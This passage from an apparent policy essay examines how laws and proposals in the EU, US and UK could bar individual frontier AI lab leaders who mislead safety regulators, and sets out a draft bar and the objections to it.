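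This argument has more force where a founder has kept away from the paperwork. Barring the head of safety might still do some good by making the next one refuse to sign a doubtful report, but it might equally make careful people turn the job down. No study has followed the successors of barred managers to see which happens more often.

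## Writing a bar for frontier AI

Whether a bar removes the right person depends largely on its wording, and no legislature has yet written one for AI. The AI laws now in force mostly impose fines on companies. The harshest bills would impose prison sentences, but not the milder penalty of barring someone from leading a lab.

### What AI laws say about individuals

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market, but it cannot remove the developer's chief executive.

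California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, an article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. California's law is the closest match for the example lab because it forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. If the lab were worth $300 billion, the maximum penalty for one violation would be 1/300,000 of its value, and the founder would stay in charge. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. None of the three laws appears to let a state bar a person from running a lab.

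In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). ARI's federal blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, focuses more on individuals and would require each developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework. A regulator would then know whom to question about a false report, but a founder could give the job to the head of safety and avoid being named.

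Tsetis (2026), an investor in Anthropic and xAI, argues for personal accountability in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*. He points out that an executive who misstates revenue to investors can be personally liable, while one whose decisions endanger the public is not. He co-founded the supplement company Nutrafol, and writes that personal liability made him look for risks that were not on any checklist.

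Tsetis wants consequences for leaders who release systems they know are seriously risky, who underfund safety teams or ignore their warnings, or who hide problems from regulators and the public, as the example lab's founder did. Tsetis leaves open whether the consequences should be civil or criminal. His evidence is mostly his own experience in a very different industry, but his complaint that companies treat fines as "just another line item" supports a bar at least as well as it supports prison.

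### The UK superintelligence bill

Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would make lab leaders liable to life in prison. The campaign group ControlAI says in its *UK ASI Draft Bill* that it drafted the bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it.

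*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not back the bill but is exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Bills from backbench MPs very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill is still worth reading closely for its attempt to specify exactly who inside a lab is responsible.

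ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Clause 7 makes it a crime to intentionally or recklessly develop such a system or help develop one. Clause 14 bans automated AI research unless people specify or approve its aims and methods before each main stage. Both offences carry up to life in prison. Because labs already give AI agents a growing share of their research, a lab leader could break clause 14 without coming close to developing superintelligence.

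The bill's test of recklessness is stricter than the one in British finance. Under clause 8, a court asks whether a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have stopped. A leader who sincerely thought the danger was negligible could therefore be guilty, especially if they had ignored warnings or test results.

Under clause 17, judges are to consider an offender's level of control when choosing a sentence, and whether the offender had "executive or senior decision-making authority". Under the bill, this covers directors, de facto directors, shadow directors and anyone with a significant role in managing a substantial part of the work. A chief scientist without a board seat would count, as would a founder who had resigned but still gave the board instructions. The draft cites section 250 of the Companies Act 2006 for these definitions, but the Act defines shadow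 directors in section 251.

Clause 22 defines guilt very broadly. It treats anyone "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence as having committed it too. To escape guilt, a defendant must show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A founder who used their votes to install directors who would start a banned project might well be partly responsible, as might a junior engineer who worked on it.

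Clause 38 covers people abroad who direct, control or materially influence work in the UK. The court can consider who approved the funding, set the technical goals or allocated staff and computing power. A founder in California who approved a London team's budget could be covered. But work done wholly outside the UK is not an offence, so the founder could avoid the law by moving the project abroad.

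The bill does not provide for disqualification orders. A court could still disqualify a convicted chief executive under section 2 of the 1986 Act, because the bill's main offences are indictable and a chief executive would usually have committed them in managing a company. But a disqualification normally begins 21 days after the court makes the order, so much of it could run out while the person was in prison.

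Clause 26 is the closest thing in the bill to a bar. It lets the Home Secretary issue a notice ordering a person to stop a specified activity if the minister reasonably believes the person has broken the law, or is likely to, and that continuing could contribute to superintelligence. "Person" includes an individual, so the Home Secretary could order a founder to stop directing a training run. The draft sets no maximum period for a notice and requires no hearing. Disobeying a notice without a reasonable excuse is punishable by up to two years in prison.

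The offence in clause 19 is probably the most relevant to the example lab's founder. It covers giving false information to conceal something, and also carries up to two years in prison. It would apply only if the founder supplied the test results under the bill's own rules on monitoring or precautions.

A separate government proposal could make it easier to gather evidence for a bar. In October 2026 ministers tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give them broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

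### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a similar American bill on 3 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office.

According to Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people who violate or try to get around the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter. The definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so prosecutors might argue that some current models already qualify.

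The summary mentions no ban on holding office. Dissolving a lab would not stop a leader who avoided prison from starting another. Prosecutors would have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt to imprison anyone, so a case like Staley's, which the FCA won on the balance of probabilities, might lead to no personal penalty. Pinsent Masons thought the bill was unlikely to progress because it conflicts with the Trump administration's support for AI development.

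### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calls for an American standards body to test models before release. It would be modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. Industry would provide most of its funding, and the federal government would oversee it. Labs would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Later, a frontier model would have to pass the tests before a lab could deploy it in the United States.

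Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Within days of his essay, the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

FINRA licenses people who work in securities (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026) and can bar them. Its member firms cannot employ a barred person, even as a clerk. The person can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court.

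Hassabis's proposal does not include this power. The closest it comes is a suggestion to encourage labs to adopt good practices such as "vetting key personnel". The labs would do that vetting themselves, and the essay sets out no consequence for a chief executive who failed it. Dario Amodei prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release immediately, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The aviation agency can also revoke a pilot's certificate, so both men have based their proposals on bodies that can remove individuals in their own industries.

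Giving the proposed body FINRA's power to bar people would be difficult. A broker generally has to belong to FINRA to deal with the public, but a lab could leave a voluntary scheme to protect its founder from a bar. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending one of them. An AI body that relied on five large companies for most of its budget would find it much harder to bar the head of one.

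In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA would probably violate the Constitution if it used a fast-track process to expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An American AI body would therefore probably need a government agency to review its most serious penalties before they took effect.

### A draft bar

The table sets out the author's own draft, which no government or campaign group has proposed. Most of its parts come from existing powers or the proposals above, but the time limits and most of the thresholds are matters of judgement.

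| Part | Draft term | Main model |
|---|---|---|
| Labs covered | Any corporate group that spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year, listed on a public register | ARI's spending threshold |
| Trigger | Knowingly or recklessly giving a safety regulator materially false information, or causing a breach of a binding safety rule that could lead to serious harm | FCA cases and the nuclear misconduct rule |
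| Decision-maker | A judge and two technical experts, on the regulator's application, within six months | The UK's Upper Tribunal |
| Emergency suspension | Immediate if serious harm is imminent or the person is obstructing an investigation; lapses after 72 hours unless the regulator applies to the tribunal, and after 60 days unless the tribunal extends it after a hearing | ARI's emergency orders |
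| Banned functions | Directing, supervising or privately advising on training, testing, release, budgets or senior appointments at any covered lab, paid or unpaid; any work at the person's old lab | Nuclear orders and US health exclusions |
| Ownership | Independent trustees cast the person's votes while the bar lasts | The TWA voting trust |
| Duties on others | Labs must take reasonable care not to let a barred person do banned work; suppliers must not provide more than $1 million a year of computing power for AI training to a business that person directs | Employers' duty under section 56, and clause 12 of the UK bill |
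| Length and review | Up to five years, or ten for a second bar; review at the halfway point; renewal only if the regulator proves a continuing risk | UK director disqualification, with a new review rule |
| Breach | Up to two years in prison | UK director disqualification |

The trigger clearly covers the founder of the example lab. The regulator would have to prove to the tribunal, on the balance of probabilities, that the founder knew the results were false. It would not need to show an insolvency, a conviction or a deceived investor.

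Recklessness here means what it does in British finance, so someone who published an honest but badly mistaken estimate of a model's danger would keep their job. However, a founder who avoids the paperwork may escape the bar. Legislators could add a shorter bar for leaders who ignored a written warning from their own testing team.

Six months is an ambitious deadline when the case against Staley took more than five years. But the tribunal would have a fairly narrow question to decide, which is what the founder knew when the lab submitted the results. Emails and test logs should show most of this. If the founder wanted more time, the tribunal could grant it on condition that the founder stepped aside in the meantime. Only the regulator could bring a case, so a competitor could not use the law the way Musk tried to use charity law against Altman.

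An American version should keep fines out of bar proceedings, which would reduce but not remove the risk that the Jarkesy ruling gives the founder a right to a jury.

The founder's lie would not justify an emergency suspension by itself, because it has already happened. The regulator might have a case for suspension if the lab was about to release the model whose results were false, but an order to delay the release would probably be enough. Suspending the founder makes more sense if they have started deleting test logs or dismissing the people who ran the tests. The trustees would have to take over the founder's votes during the suspension as well. Otherwise the founder could replace the board, much as Odey replaced his executive committee.

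Once barred, the founder could not return to the lab as a scientific adviser. The draft allows junior technical work at other labs but not at the founder's own, because former subordinates would probably treat the founder's suggestions as instructions. The order could still allow a supervised handover of up to 90 days.

Trustees would cast the founder's votes during a temporary bar, but a permanent bar would call for converting the founder's shares instead. The ownership term would need different wording at Anthropic, where no founder personally holds the votes attached to the Class F share. The order would instead have to stop the barred founder from helping decide how those votes are cast.

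The $100 million threshold would let a barred founder start a small lab and run it lawfully until it passed the threshold. The duty on suppliers is meant to close this gap. Clause 12 of the UK bill offers a way to enforce that duty, since suppliers designated by ministers would have to record who receives computing power, how much and for what purpose. All suppliers, designated or not, would have to report suspected offences.

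The limit on suppliers has to be low, because a $10 million limit would have missed DeepSeek's final training run for V3. Even with a $1 million limit, a founder could evade it by splitting an order among several shell companies, unless the regulator compared records from different suppliers.

If Britain alone passed this law, the founder would lose control of the lab's British work, and wording like clause 38 would extend the bar to instructions sent from California. The founder could still run the parent company's American work. An American law would do much more, because the parent is a Delaware company, though other countries would not have to recognise the bar.

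The founder would probably receive the full five years, the same as the nuclear contractor who lied about one gauge. The draft makes the regulator prove its case again to renew a bar, whereas the FCA leaves the banned person to argue for release. The draft's rule would sometimes let a dangerous person return because the evidence had become too old to rely on. It would also prevent a regulator from keeping someone out indefinitely by doing nothing, which is a serious risk in an industry with so few employers.

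### Objections to an AI bar

Evidence about frontier models is often secret, so an accused leader might not see the case against them. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer and senior executive at an American defence contractor, faced a similar problem in the 1950s. He lost his security clearance, and with it his job, partly because of confidential statements from people he could not question. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 1959 because neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised a process that denied him the chance to question them.

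An AI law should therefore let the accused, or at least a lawyer with security clearance, see everything the tribunal relies on. If the regulator refuses to disclose a document on those terms, it should have to make its case without that document.

Suspending someone before a hearing is easier to defend. In FDIC v. Mallen (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let a regulator suspend an indicted bank president before giving him a hearing. The law guaranteed a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within another 60. But a grand jury had already found enough evidence to charge him, whereas nobody independent would have checked the evidence against a lab leader, which is why the draft has a 72-hour limit.

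Some researchers would fear that a bar could be used to silence people. American law on investment advisers already distinguishes advising clients from publishing. The SEC barred Christopher Lowe from working with investment advisers after he was convicted of several offences, including taking a client's money, but he kept publishing investment newsletters. In 1985 the Supreme Court let him continue because the newsletters gave every reader the same general commentary and so fell outside the law on advisers. Three justices would have relied on the First Amendment instead.

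The draft also draws the line between private advice to a lab and work that anyone can read. Legislators probably have to accept that a barred founder's old lab could use whatever the founder published. The trigger should not discourage candour either, since the bar applies to false reports, not bad results. The UK bill is a greater threat to ordinary research, because it would criminalise intentional work towards superintelligence even when that work was only an "adjunct to research for other purposes".

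Political misuse is the most worrying objection. According to ARI's blueprint, the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". ARI reports that in June 2026 the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. A government with that much discretion over who may lead a lab could threaten any executive who criticised it.

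The United States has removed a leading scientist unfairly before. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War and later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The hearing relied partly on illegal wiretaps. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US energy secretary cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

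A short list of triggers, an independent tribunal and published reasons would make that kind of abuse harder. They are also a reason to prefer the draft to clause 26 of the UK bill, which would let a minister act alone. They would do less to prevent selective enforcement. If three labs filed misleading reports and the regulator pursued only the one whose founder had criticised the president, the case might still be sound on its facts. To limit this, the regulator should have to publish its reasons for dropping comparable cases, and the tribunal should be able to reject an application brought for an improper purpose. A government that appointed loyal regulators and judges could probably defeat these protections too.

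A country that bars a brilliant person may also lose them to a rival. In 1950 the United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, over alleged communist links that he denied. It kept him in the country for five years, then let him leave for China, where he led the development of Chinese missiles.

Qian's case is a strong reason not to bar people on suspicion, but a weaker reason to keep a leader who has lied to a safety regulator, because the public benefits much less from an expert whose reports nobody can trust. The draft also gives a barred person some reason to stay in the country, because they could still do junior research, teach and publish, and the bar would normally end after five years. A founder may still prefer to run another frontier lab abroad if offered one.
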